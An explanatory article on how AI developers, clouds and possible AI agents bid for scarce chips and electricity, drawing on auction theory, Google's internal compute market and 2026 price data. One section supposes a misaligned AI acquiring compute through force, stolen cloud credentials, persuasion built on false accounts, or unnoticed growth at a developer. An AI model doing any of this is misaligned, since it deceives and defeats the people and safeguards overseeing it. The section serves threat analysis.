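# Competitive bidding for scarce computing power and electricity among rival AI developers and AI agents

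## What is being bid for, who is bidding, and what would it mean for money to decide?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. It comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In 2026 buyers wanted more compute than suppliers could deliver. AI companies, cloud companies, start-ups and governments offered high prices, long commitments and large advance payments for capacity that would otherwise have gone to someone else. This is competitive bidding in the economist's sense, although most of it happens in private negotiations rather than formal auctions.

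People outside the industry follow the contest because of the claim that whoever can pay the most will get the most compute, then the most capable AI, and then the most influence. The claim would also apply to AI systems, if some of them one day earn and spend money in pursuit of their own goals.

### Chips, buildings and power

The main chip being bid for is the accelerator, which carries out the vast number of simple calculations that make up an AI model. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from the American company Nvidia, under names such as H100, H200, B200, B300 and GB300. Customers who do not own accelerators rent them by the GPU-hour, meaning one accelerator for one hour. Training a large model takes a cluster of many accelerators, connected by a fast network and working on one job.

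Very few companies make the parts of AI chips. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), tracked three of these parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic dies at high speed. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which sets logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

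A shortage of any one part holds up the finished chip, and the scarcest part has changed over time. According to Epoch AI, it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory, partly because newer accelerators carry much more of it (288 gigabytes on the B300, compared with 141 on the H200). Packaging was still a problem in 2026, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

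Accelerators then need a data center, which provides floor space, cooling, networking and above all power. The industry therefore measures large sites in megawatts. A 50-megawatt cluster holds roughly 24,000 GB300 accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also arranges GPU rentals, so it has a stake in the market it describes.)

Electricity has its own supply chain of power plants, transformers and transmission lines. A new site also needs the grid operator's agreement to connect, and projects wait for it in an interconnection queue. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to double their electricity use by 2030. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also reported that the number of proposed projects was straining planning systems and delaying grid connections.

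### Why extra money raises the price before it adds supply

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to volume, Wei said in remarks quoted by the industry site SemiWiki. TSMC's figure is more than five years if it includes developing the manufacturing technology. Memory plants take three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. A single plant costs $15–20 billion, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For power equipment, *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, reports waits of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines.

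Over a few months, then, supply is close to fixed. Suppose that 100,000 accelerators are for sale this year and that two buyers each spend their entire $1 billion budget on them. The clearing price, at which the amount buyers want equals the amount available, is $20,000, and each buyer gets 50,000 chips. If both budgets double, the price doubles and each buyer still gets 50,000. If only one budget doubles, the price rises to $30,000 and the richer buyer gets two thirds of the chips. The extra money moves chips from one buyer to the other without adding any. If the same chip would sell for $15,000 once factories caught up, half of the $30,000 is a scarcity premium, the part of a price that exists only because supply cannot expand quickly.

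Much the same has happened with grid equipment. The IEA found in *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* that since 2019 the price of power transformers has risen by around 75% after inflation and that of cables has nearly doubled. Buyers of some specialised cables still wait more than five years. Five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centers, than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Yet in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) the IEA kept its central forecast of data-center demand to 2030 close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks in energy and chip supply.

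The supply available to AI buyers is not completely fixed, partly because they can take capacity from other customers. The four big American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so Epoch AI judged that they could get more by outbidding buyers such as phone makers. Memory producers can likewise switch lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, though they give up about three units of ordinary memory for each unit of high-bandwidth memory, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*. As AI's share grows, there is less capacity left to take. CSIS cites a projection that data centers will take roughly 70% of world memory output in 2026.

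Money can also bring forward future supply. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them, and TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion. This spending adds little supply at first. Park (2026) noted in *TSMC: No Sign at All of Slowing Chip Demand*, a Korean report on the company's October call, that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year and that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

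Sources disagree about how much of the scarcity is physical, at least for memory. CSIS described manufacturers as struggling to expand fast enough, while the market research firm IDC (2026) described them as deliberately holding back after earlier booms ended badly, and letting prices reflect the scarcity. Both accounts can be right, because a plant begun in 2026 could not relieve the shortage in 2027, but manufacturers chose how many plants to begin in earlier years. If IDC is right, high prices encourage less new supply than textbook economics suggests, because sellers profit from the shortage.

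### The bidders

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models, want the largest blocks of compute. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers dominate rental contracts of four to five years, while smaller laboratories and start-ups mostly rent for one to three. Providers rent out the remaining capacity by the hour or for a few weeks. Many long contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it.

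Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out compute and also use a great deal of it. CSIS cites a projection that these three companies and Meta would raise their combined annual spending on AI data centers from $217 billion in 2024 to about $650 billion in 2026. Some of the large cloud companies also design their own accelerators and train their own models, so a developer may rent from a rival. Neoclouds, which are cloud providers that specialise in AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, bid against the large clouds for hardware and sell to many of the same customers.

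Start-ups are the clearest example of budget-constrained bidders, whose offers depend on how much money they have or can borrow rather than on what the compute is worth to them. Credit matters as much as cash. SemiAnalysis described deals in which a large cloud company signs a neocloud's contract and resells the capacity to an AI developer, because lenders offer the neocloud better terms when its customer has a top credit rating.

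Governments bid too, directly or through national AI projects, and TechInsights listed these among the buyers competing for the same memory.

A very large order affects rivals whatever its purpose. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, around 40% of world output of the main type of computer memory. Such a purchase has a use value, from the computing it makes possible, and may also have a foreclosure value, from keeping an input away from competitors. A buyer who counts both will rationally offer more than one who counts only the use value.

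Two other kinds of bidder mostly do not exist yet. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through software, including by spending money. An agent with a budget could in principle rent compute for its own use. An AI faction would be a group of people, AI systems or both that pools its resources and competes with other such groups. Either would buy in the same market as the companies, from the same sellers and at the same prices.

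### Three links from money to influence

To say that money decides is to claim that money buys compute, that compute improves capability, and that capability brings influence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which firms that can finance large projects or reserve scarce capacity years ahead get the compute to build better models, which attract customers, whose revenue pays for more infrastructure. These firms gain influence when their terms of service and technical standards settle matters that the people affected cannot easily negotiate, which Marciniak calls private governance. The article is a narrative review, so it gives reasons to expect the loop but does not measure its strength.

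The effect of money on influence depends on the strength of each link. Let *a* be the percentage rise in a bidder's compute when its money rises by 1%, *b* the percentage rise in capability when compute rises by 1%, and *c* the percentage rise in influence when capability rises by 1%. A 1% rise in money then raises influence by roughly *a × b × c* percent. If any of the three is zero, money has no effect. If all three are one half, the product is one eighth, and a bidder that doubles its money gains only about 9% more influence. Influence has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the claim can fail even if none of the three is zero.

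The first link breaks when a seller or a government refuses a buyer who can pay. The second weakens if skill, data or better algorithms let a poorer developer match a richer one. The third weakens if rivals can copy a capable model cheaply, or if influence depends mostly on votes, armies or established customers. Money might still buy influence directly, for instance through lobbying, but that would be a separate claim that doesn't depend on compute.

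One way to test the first link is to imagine a poor bidder with a rich bidder's budget but otherwise unchanged. Money decides who gets compute if the poor bidder would soon have as much compute as the rich one, but not if it would still lack chips because of its nationality, its place in a queue or its history with the supplier.

The evidence on whether money decides is mixed at the narrowest point of the supply chain. Wei told analysts that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. Instead, the company works with them on how to divide its wafers among types of chip. It also adjusts customers' demand figures downward and checks the progress of their data centers so that its chips do not end up in storage. A seller that holds its price below the clearing price has to ration some other way, and TSMC seems to favor long-standing customers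 that are ready to install the chips. Still, a company needs a great deal of money to become that kind of customer, and TSMC's gross margin of 67.7% does not suggest that its prices are low.

The evidence from memory chips is also mixed. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, warned in November 2026 that the shortage would become so severe that "even money can't buy goods", as Herbst (2026) reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Suppliers were already delivering less than Team Group's contracts specified. But the company made up the difference by paying 30% to 50% above the contract price on the spot market, where goods sell for immediate delivery. Money could therefore still buy memory, and the warning came from a seller whose quarterly revenue had just hit a record.

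### Rival routes, and why they matter for misaligned AI

Misaligned AI means an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Nearly any such goal would be easier to reach with more compute, because compute lets a system run more copies of itself, work on a problem for longer or train a successor. How a misaligned system might get compute is therefore a safety question, and purchase is only one of the possible answers. The others are:

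- Force, which covers the physical seizure of chips or data centers and threats against the people who run them.
- Theft, for example by breaking into a cloud provider's systems and running unauthorised work on its machines, or by stealing the credentials of a paying customer.
- Persuasion, in which people or other AI systems hand over access because they trust the system, sympathise with it or believe a false account of what it is doing.
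- Official permission, where a government or grid operator decides who may buy chips, build a site or connect to the network.

Suppose that many AI systems of similar ability exist under different owners, and that none can take what it wants because the others, and governments, would resist. A system would then grow mainly by buying compute, so its growth would depend on how much it earned. A misaligned system that earned little would stay small however hostile its goals were, but one that earned more than its competitors could outgrow them without breaking a law or doing anything that looked like an attack. On this view, the things to watch are revenue, bank accounts and providers' checks of who their customers are and who owns them.

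The opposing view starts from the fact that prices constrain only those who have to pay them. A system that can break into data centers at little risk has no reason to bid for computing power, and its budget would be almost no help in predicting its prospects. Budgets would be just as little help if officials allocated scarce power and chips by nationality or public purpose. In either case, cybersecurity, physical security and the integrity of the officials would matter much more than purchasing power.

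The disagreement depends largely on how evenly matched the competing systems are, and on whether owners and governments can enforce property rights against software that copies itself and works at machine speed. Even if theft or permission decided the outcome, wealth might still help, though less directly, because a rich bidder can pay for guards, hackers, advertising and lobbyists.

Neither view fits well if a misaligned system is already running at a wealthy developer, on compute the developer bought for it. The system would not need its own money or stolen access as long as the developer kept expanding its use. Its growth would depend on the developer's budget and on whether anyone noticed the misalignment.

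## When does the largest budget win a contest for a fixed supply?

Google uses an internal market to divide several hundred thousand accelerators for training AI models among its teams. *Quota Marketplace*, by Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026), who built the system, describes the market, whose rules specify exactly how many chips a bid obtains. The same arithmetic applies wherever buyers with limited money compete for a supply that cannot grow quickly, although no public market for compute works quite like this one.

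### How Google's internal market turns a budget into chips

Google traditionally divided its chips among business units every quarter or half-year, and administrators in each unit assigned them to teams. Sivan and colleagues call such a fixed allotment a static pool. It works when demand is steady, but a team's needs can jump before a product demonstration or conference deadline, and new chips arrive daily. Units with spare chips often had no easy way to pass them to units that were short.

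In the Quota Marketplace, each team instead receives an income in credits, an internal Google currency. Software works down the team's queue of jobs, estimates what each would cost to run and combines the costs into a bid for each type of chip. Users can set a maximum price for a job, and a dashboard shows current and past prices to the whole company. About once a minute, the system compares all the bids with the chips available and sets a new price for each type.

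Let *d* be the number of chips a team wants, *b* the credits it is willing to spend on them and *p* the price per chip. The team receives

min(*d*, *b* / *p*)

chips, which is the smaller of what it wants and what it can afford. The system looks for the lowest price at which these amounts add up to no more than the supply. If there are enough chips for everyone, the price is zero.

Purchasing power in this market comes from administrators. Company-level administrators give each business unit a market weight, which fixes the unit's total purchasing power, and the unit's own administrators decide how many credits each of their teams earns. If a unit with weight *W* issues *C* credits an hour, each credit is worth *W* / *C* in a common currency. A unit with a weight of 1,000 that issues 500 credits an hour makes each one worth 2. If it issues 1,000, each is worth 1. Issuing more credits lets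 a unit shift chips among its own teams, but it does not win chips from other units. (There is a loophole: a unit can save up credits and then issue fewer, which makes the saved ones more valuable. Sivan and colleagues have not found a fix that users would also find simple.)

Real money also matters, because each unit pays Google in dollars for its market weight and could have spent them on staff or other equipment. But a team that runs short of credits has to ask its administrators for more, and they judge the request by the team's importance to the business. If Google gave a poor team a rich team's credits, the poor team would soon have about as many chips as the rich one, so the people who allocate credits effectively decide who gets the chips. Google can also pull chips out of the market within minutes when one of its products gets a sudden surge of users, whatever the teams have bid.

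Chips that a unit already owns also increase what its teams can buy. Units that bought their own accelerators before the market existed keep preferential access to them, and the system counts these chips as free when it averages the price that the unit's teams pay. If a unit owns 50 chips and buys another 50 at a price of 10, its teams pay 5 for each of the 100, so each credit buys twice as many chips as it would in a unit that owns none.

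The market seems to keep chips busier. Sivan and colleagues compared two pools of the same popular type of chip, each with hundreds of thousands of accelerators. On average, 93% of the chips in the Quota Marketplace were in use, against 75% in the conventional pool. The gap was wider for work that the company had prioritised. Jobs without an assigned priority, which ran on machines that would otherwise have been idle, used 33.5% of the chips in the conventional pool and 5.67% in the market. That leaves about 41% of the chips in the conventional pool and 87% in the market for prioritised work. The comparison covers one type of chip, and the pools may have differed in other ways. It also measures how busy the chips were and whether the work had priority, not how much the work was worth.

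Teams also responded to prices without being told to. A new type of accelerator was very cheap at first because few teams had adapted their software to it. News of the low price spread by chat and email, and the price soon rose almost to that of a comparable older chip.

### How much a bigger budget adds

Suppose 100 chips are available and three bidders have budgets of 600, 300 and 100. Each wants as many chips as it can get. The budgets add up to 1,000, so the price is 10 per chip and the bidders receive 60, 30 and 10 chips.

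If the richest bidder doubles its budget to 1,200, the total rises to 1,600 and the price to 16. That bidder gets 75 chips, 15 more than before, although it spends twice as much. The other two bidders spend the same as before and get 18.75 and 6.25 chips.

Now suppose the richest bidder still has a budget of 600 but can use only 40 chips. The other two spend their combined 400 on the remaining 60, so the price falls to 6.67 per chip and the richest bidder pays 267 for its 40. The bidder with 300 gets 45 chips, more than the richest bidder, and the bidder with 100 gets 15.

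| Situation | Price per chip | Richest bidder | Middle bidder | Poorest bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets of 600, 300 and 100 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Richest bidder's budget doubles to 1,200 | 16 | 75 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| Richest bidder wants only 40 chips | 6.67 | 40 | 45 | 15 |

When all bidders spend their whole budgets, each bidder's share of the chips equals its share of the money. A bidder that increases its spending by 1% gets about (1 − *s*)% more chips, where *s* is the share it already has. That is about 0.4% more for the bidder with 60 chips and 0.9% more for the bidder with 10. Extra money buys less compute for a bidder that already dominates the market, because more of the money goes to raising the price of its own chips. Against rivals with a combined 400, a bidder needs 3,600 to get 90 of the 100 chips and 39,600 to get 99.

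By this arithmetic, no bidder can completely shut out rivals who will pay any price, but real buyers stop when a chip costs more than they could earn with it. If the two smaller bidders will pay no more than 30 per chip, a rival with slightly more than 3,000 to spend can push the price past 30 and take all 100. This makes sense only if the chips are worth that much to it, or if it benefits in some other way from leaving its rivals with none.

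A smaller bidder can also win for a short time by saving. If the budgets of 600, 300 and 100 are for one round of bidding, and the poorest bidder saves until the tenth round, it has 1,000 to spend then. The price that round is 19, and the saver gets about 53 chips, more than anyone else. Steady spending would have brought it 100 chips over the ten rounds, but saving could still make sense for a small laboratory that needs a large cluster for one short training run. Google limits such surges by requiring a team to have enough credits to sustain its bid's rate of spending for two hours. Other caps on bids keep teams from hoarding credits and then flooding the market with them.

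Sivan and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of their market, no reallocation can make one team better off without making another worse off. The proof assumes that no team is large enough to move the price by itself. This assumption is reasonable for thousands of Google engineers, but a frontier developer that buys a sizeable part of a year's supply does move the price, and can take this into account when it decides how much to buy. The proof also treats chips as infinitely divisible. In practice, a job may need 64 chips wired together in a cube, and a team that can afford only 50 cannot run it.

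### Auctions in which bidders run short of money

Dividing chips in proportion to spending makes little sense when a customer needs the whole cluster. Economists have studied such contests as auctions in which each bidder has a budget that may be smaller than its value, meaning what the item is worth to it.

*Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) compares first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions, both of which the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. When nobody is short of money, the best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid the item's full value to the bidder, because the bid affects only whether the bidder wins. In a first-price auction, bidders offer less than the item is worth to them so that they make a profit if they win.

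Suppose a laboratory values a cluster at 100 but can spend only 60, while a large company values it at 80 and can spend 90. In a second-price auction, the laboratory bids 60 and the company bids 80. The company wins at a price of 60, even though it values the cluster less, because it has more money to spend.

In a first-price auction the result can be different. Suppose each bidder knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and ignores the other's budget. Each bidder's best bid is then half its value. The laboratory bids 50, which it can afford, the company bids 40, and the laboratory wins. A limited budget also has a different effect from a lower value, since a bidder that valued the cluster at 60 and had unlimited funds would have bid 30 and lost.

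Che and Gale proved that when bidders face absolute spending limits, first-price auctions produce more revenue for the seller on average, and more total value, than second-price auctions. Roughly, this is because bids are lower in first-price auctions and so hit spending limits less often. In the example, the seller gets 50 from a first-price auction rather than 60, but the ranking holds over the whole range of possible bidders. The ranking by revenue still holds if bidders can borrow. A negotiated contract, in which the buyer pays what it offered, is probably more like a first-price auction. The first-price format reduces the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it. If the laboratory could spend only 30, it would lose in either format.

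Governments that sell rights or award contracts have long faced this problem. In an earlier working paper, *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers*, Che and Gale (1994) noted that worries about small firms' limited finances come up repeatedly in government auctions.

Borrowing can reverse the advantage of the richer bidder. Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, studied auctions in which bidders can borrow and declare bankruptcy. If the interest rate is above a threshold, bidders with high budgets win and bankruptcies are rare. Below it, the bidder with the least money wins and is also the most likely to go bankrupt.

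A start-up with little money can outbid a rich company if it can borrow at a low enough interest rate. Suppose a cluster is equally likely to earn 200 or nothing, so it earns 100 on average. A rich company that pays in cash will bid up to 100. A start-up has 10 of its own and borrows the rest. If the project fails, the start-up loses its 10 and the lender bears the remaining loss. With an interest-free loan, the start-up can bid up to 190, because at that price it would gain 10 if the project succeeded and lose 10 if it failed. If the lender charges 100% interest to cover its risk, the start-up can bid no more than 100, and at higher rates the rich company wins.

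Many companies that rent out AI chips finance their purchases with debt. A neocloud with little cash of its own can sometimes bid like a rich company because its customer's good credit rating lets it borrow more. When credit is cheap, the winner may be the company with the least of its own money at risk.

Limited budgets can also leave a seller with no price at which demand equals supply. Suppose two start-ups each value the same cluster at 10 million dollars but can pay at most 5 million. At any price up to 5 million, both want it, and at any higher price, neither can buy it. The seller must then choose between them in some other way, such as by lottery, past dealings or a judgment of their prospects. Van der Laan and Yang (2016), in *An ascending multi-item auction with financially constrained bidders*, found that such a price typically doesn't exist when a seller offers several different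 items to buyers with limited budgets. They designed an auction for these cases that reaches a weaker kind of balance, which they call equilibrium underallotment.

### Paying to keep a rival out

The bidders in all these examples want compute for their own use, but a company may also want it to keep a rival from using it. Suppose one company earns 100 as the only provider of some AI service. One more block of compute is for sale, enough for an entrant to offer the same service. If the entrant gets the block, the two companies compete, prices fall, and each earns 35.

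The entrant will pay at most 35 for the block, since that is all it can earn with it. If the entrant wins, the incumbent's profit falls from 100 to 35, so the incumbent will pay up to 65 for the block even if it has no use for it. In an open auction the incumbent wins for a little over 35 and keeps a profit of nearly 65 instead of 35.

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarise it, a monopolist has an incentive to patent a new technology before anyone else does if this costs less than the profit it protects. The monopolist may then neither use the patent nor license it to others.

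In the example, the incumbent can pay more than the entrant because competition shrinks the total profit, not because it is wealthier. Even with ten times as much cash, the entrant would stop at 35, because paying more would lose it money. The incumbent earns 100 alone, but the two companies together earn only 70, and much of the difference goes to customers through lower prices. Pre-emptive buying therefore makes most sense when the entrant would sell a close substitute. If the entrant would instead reach new customers, so that each company earned 60, the incumbent would lose only 40 and the entrant would outbid it.

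The *Ex Parte Submission of the United States Department of Justice* (2013) addressed the same problem in the market for radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry mobile phone signals. It advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions spectrum, on how much one carrier should be able to hold. It distinguished a carrier's use value for spectrum from its foreclosure value, which here is the benefit of preventing rivals from improving their services and eroding the carrier's existing business. A carrier's bid reflects both, but customers benefit only from the use, so the highest bidder is not necessarily the one that would benefit them most.

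The department argued that foreclosure value grows as a market becomes more concentrated and profit margins widen, because a dominant carrier then has more to lose from new competition. It might buy spectrum and leave it unused. A rival without enough spectrum would have to build more towers to offer the same service, so its costs would rise even if it stayed in business. The two leading American carriers held 78% of the low-frequency spectrum, which reaches best into buildings and across rural areas. The department recommended clear rules, announced before an auction, to ensure that smaller national carriers could buy some.

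The department also acknowledged good reasons to buy a lot of spectrum. Doubling a carrier's spectrum can, under certain conditions, more than double its capacity, although such benefits taper off as holdings grow. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, objected to the department's proposal, arguing that foreclosure value did not justify designing the auction to favor two particular carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, and that the FCC should judge the outcome by use value alone.

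The two sides differed mainly on who would make the best use of new spectrum. The department presumed that the leading carriers' rivals would, unless there was compelling evidence that the leading carriers were using their spectrum efficiently and still running out of capacity. It needed a presumption because no one can tell from a bid how much of it is foreclosure value, the value of keeping the spectrum from rivals. The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's reported memory orders. A company might place orders that large because it expects to need that much memory, or because it also wants its competitors to have less.

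### Raising a rival's costs

A buyer can gain from a shortage without driving anyone out of the market, by making it more expensive for its rivals to operate. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted this strategy with the more familiar one of selling at a loss until competitors give up, which cuts rivals' revenue instead. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, developed the idea into a legal test in which a court should ask whether a company's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs and, if so, whether this lets the company raise its own prices above the competitive level.

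In one of their best-known examples, the aluminum producer Alcoa kept its monopoly after its patents expired partly by getting some electric utilities to promise not to supply power to any other aluminum maker. Alcoa apparently bought no electricity from these utilities and paid only to exclude its rivals, who would have had to bid against each other for the remaining power.

But most large purchases do not have this effect. Krattenmaker and Salop criticised American courts for assuming that an exclusive deal must leave competitors short. The deal takes supply off the market, but it also removes the buyer's own demand. In the earlier example with 100 chips, suppose the richest bidder signs a separate contract for the 60 chips it would have won anyway. The other two then have 400 to spend on the remaining 40 chips, so they still pay 10 per chip.

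The price changes only if the large buyer takes more than it would otherwise have bought. If it signs for 80 chips, the others have 20 left, the price they pay doubles to 20, and they get 15 and 5. Krattenmaker and Salop call this overbuying. Overbuying can also hurt the buyer, because it pays the higher price on whatever it still buys in the open market. The strategy works better for a company that owns part of its supply, needs less of the input than its rivals, or has a long-term contract that fixes its price.

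The victims of exclusion often don't outbid the buyer, even though exclusion hurts them directly. Krattenmaker and Salop explained why with an example in which exclusion raises the buyer's profit from 100 to 200, cuts the rivals' combined profit from 75 to 25, and cuts the benefit to consumers from 200 to 125. The total falls from 375 to 350, so exclusion is wasteful. But the buyer would pay up to 100 to bring it about, while the rivals would pay at most 50 to prevent it. Consumers would lose another 75 but are too numerous and scattered to bid.

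A counter-bid raises the rivals' costs even when it succeeds. Suppose a supplier charges a small rival 200 per unit, and a large buyer offers the supplier 50 for every unit withheld from the rival. The supplier will now want at least 250 from the rival. If the rival pays the extra 50, it keeps its supply, but the large buyer has raised the rival's costs, as it wanted, without having to pay the 50.

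Google's internal market has a version of the same weakness. Sivan and colleagues describe a hostile team that submits a job which needs every chip of one type in one place and is set to fail as soon as it starts. The job's bid raises the price for everyone else, but teams pay only for jobs that run, so the hostile team pays nothing. Google relies partly on company policy, which forbids teams to disrupt each other deliberately. The weakness would be more serious in the auctions that researchers have proposed for AI agents, where no employer's policy might apply. One remedy is to charge for every chip the market allots, whether or not the job runs, but honest teams would then face large bills when scheduling conflicts kept their jobs from starting. Another is to charge each job for the harm it does to the others, but then every job would have its own price, and the system would be much harder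 for users to understand.

### What makes exclusion expensive

The incumbent in the pre-emption example could afford to exclude the entrant because only one block of compute was for sale. If a second block of the same size is also for sale, and either would be enough for the entrant, the incumbent has to win both to keep the entrant out. It must pay at least 35 for each, or 70 in total, to protect 65 of profit, so it does better to let the entrant in.

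New supply is therefore the most direct remedy, and the Department of Justice also recommended it for spectrum. Adding chip supply takes several years, and a large buyer might keep a rival short until the new capacity made doing so too expensive. That could be long enough to matter in AI, because several generations of models may appear in the meantime.

Exclusion also becomes harder when several companies would share the benefit. Suppose that two incumbents earn 35 each and that a third company's entry would leave all three with 20. Together the incumbents would lose 30, more than the 20 that the entrant would pay for the block. But each would lose only 15, so neither will outbid the entrant alone, and each would prefer the other to pay. They could agree to share the bill, but competition law treats this kind of agreement between competitors most harshly. Rivalry among several large developers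 thus offers small ones some protection, as long as the large ones do not cooperate.

The excluded companies can also have trouble coordinating. Krattenmaker and Salop pointed out that if several rivals face exclusion and none can pay enough to prevent it alone, they need to organize a joint counter-bid, which is costly. A large buyer may therefore succeed against many small start-ups but fail against one well-funded competitor.

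A supplier that agrees to turn customers away wants compensation for the lost sales. The compensation is small if those customers make up a minor part of its business, as they might for a memory maker that also sells to phone and car companies. Some suppliers may hold out, knowing that if the others sign exclusive deals, the excluded rivals will pay more for whatever is left. Krattenmaker and Salop expected holdouts to weaken most such schemes without defeating them. A supplier may also check what its customers do with its products, as TSMC does, which makes overbuying harder.

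The possibility of resale weakens the motive to bid against an entrant. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) points out that the argument for pre-emption depends on an unstated assumption that the winner of a patent cannot resell it. The same is true of the block of compute, which is worth 35 to the entrant and 65 to the incumbent. If the entrant won it, both would gain from a resale at, say, 50. The entrant would therefore bid up to 50 in the original auction, and the incumbent would also stop at 50 because it could buy the block afterwards at that price. The incumbent's advantage disappears, and the block goes to whichever company can acquire it at lower cost.

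This does little for customers, because the incumbent still ends up with the block and the monopoly. Salant concluded that a less efficient incumbent would not patent pre-emptively, but that one firm would still monopolise production. If contracts forbid resale, or a competition authority would block it, the original argument for pre-emption applies again.

A company that leaves chips idle gives up the money they could have earned, and the chips lose value as newer ones appear. Spectrum does not wear out, so it is cheaper to hold unused, and reserved land and grid connections are closer to spectrum in this respect. Using surplus chips for low-value work, or renting them to customers that are not competitors, keeps them from rivals at a lower cost than leaving them idle. A company may therefore be hoarding even if its data centers are full, and empty data centers may be waiting for power.

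A company also has less to gain from leaving compute idle when compute is very scarce. Suppose that one company controls all the compute for a service and that customers will pay 100 − *q* per unit when it sells *q* units. If it has enough compute for 40 units, it earns 2,400 by selling them all and only 2,100 by holding back ten. If it has enough for 80, it earns 1,600 by selling them all and 2,500 by selling 50 and leaving the rest of its compute idle.

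Eső, Nocke and White (2010), in *Competition for scarce resources*, found a similar pattern in a model where companies with identical technology compete to buy capacity. The companies end up the same size when capacity is scarce enough, but when it is less scarce, one large company hoards capacity while smaller ones run short. An increase in supply can therefore reduce total output by shifting the industry from equal companies to unequal ones. If AI compute behaves like this, the risk of hoarding could grow as the shortage eases, although a hoarder would still lose its advantage if supply kept growing.

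Other models put more weight on the danger during a shortage. In *Equilibrium strategic overbuying*, Avenel and Christin (2011) found that two companies buying from one supplier may buy more when its capacity is limited than when it is not, in order to shut each other out. In some cases the winner buys more than it can use and discards the excess. These results are consistent with each other if hoarding is most tempting when supply is small enough for one buyer to corner but larger than that buyer would want to use.

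The wish to exclude rivals does not always leave customers worse off. *Competitive foreclosure* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017) models several companies that compete for inputs from suppliers with limited capacity. In the model, the motive to exclude rivals raises both the price of the input and the total amount that companies buy. Companies with market power tend to produce too little, so the extra buying reduces this shortfall and in some cases removes it. The effect depends on suppliers being able to sell more when the price rises. When their output is close to fixed, as it was for advanced chips in 2026, the same motive mostly makes the input more expensive.

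## What did the shortage of 2026 do to prices, and who got the chips?

Much compute is sold privately, so nobody can look up its price as they can the price of oil. Several firms estimate it, and their methods differ enough that one can report a rise in the same month that another reports a fall. SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 sellers and buyers each month about one-year H100 contracts and publishes the middle half of the prices they give. It also computes an hourly composite that relies heavily on the prices clouds and marketplaces quote (SemiAnalysis, *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). The research firm Silicon Data tracks both hourly rentals and contracts, while Ornn builds its index from actual rental deals. S&P Global, whose Platts division publishes reference prices for crude oil, began daily assessments of four Nvidia chips only on 1 December 2026 (Wu, 2026, *S&P Global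 Launches Its First GPU Compute Price Indicators*).

### The end of the buyers' market

Until late 2025, renters had more bargaining power than providers. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, a blog post by the data-center contractor Introl, counted more than 300 providers in the market. Silicon Data's H100 index, which Crosley quotes, fell from $3.06 per GPU-hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, providers had plenty of chips and cut prices to keep them in use before a newer generation made them less attractive. Most people in the industry expected H100 prices to fall much further once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300), arrived in volume. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people asked why anyone needed an index for a price that would only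 go down.

Blackwell arrived, and the H100 became dearer. In SemiAnalysis' survey, the one-year price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or 38%. Quoted prices barely moved over the same months. SemiAnalysis' record of the H100 shows both, in dollars per GPU-hour, with the contract price at the midpoint of the surveyed range:

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index | On-demand rental |
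|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.35 | 4.77 | 3.90 |
| July 2025 | 1.85 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | 1.78 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.80 | sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | – | sold out |

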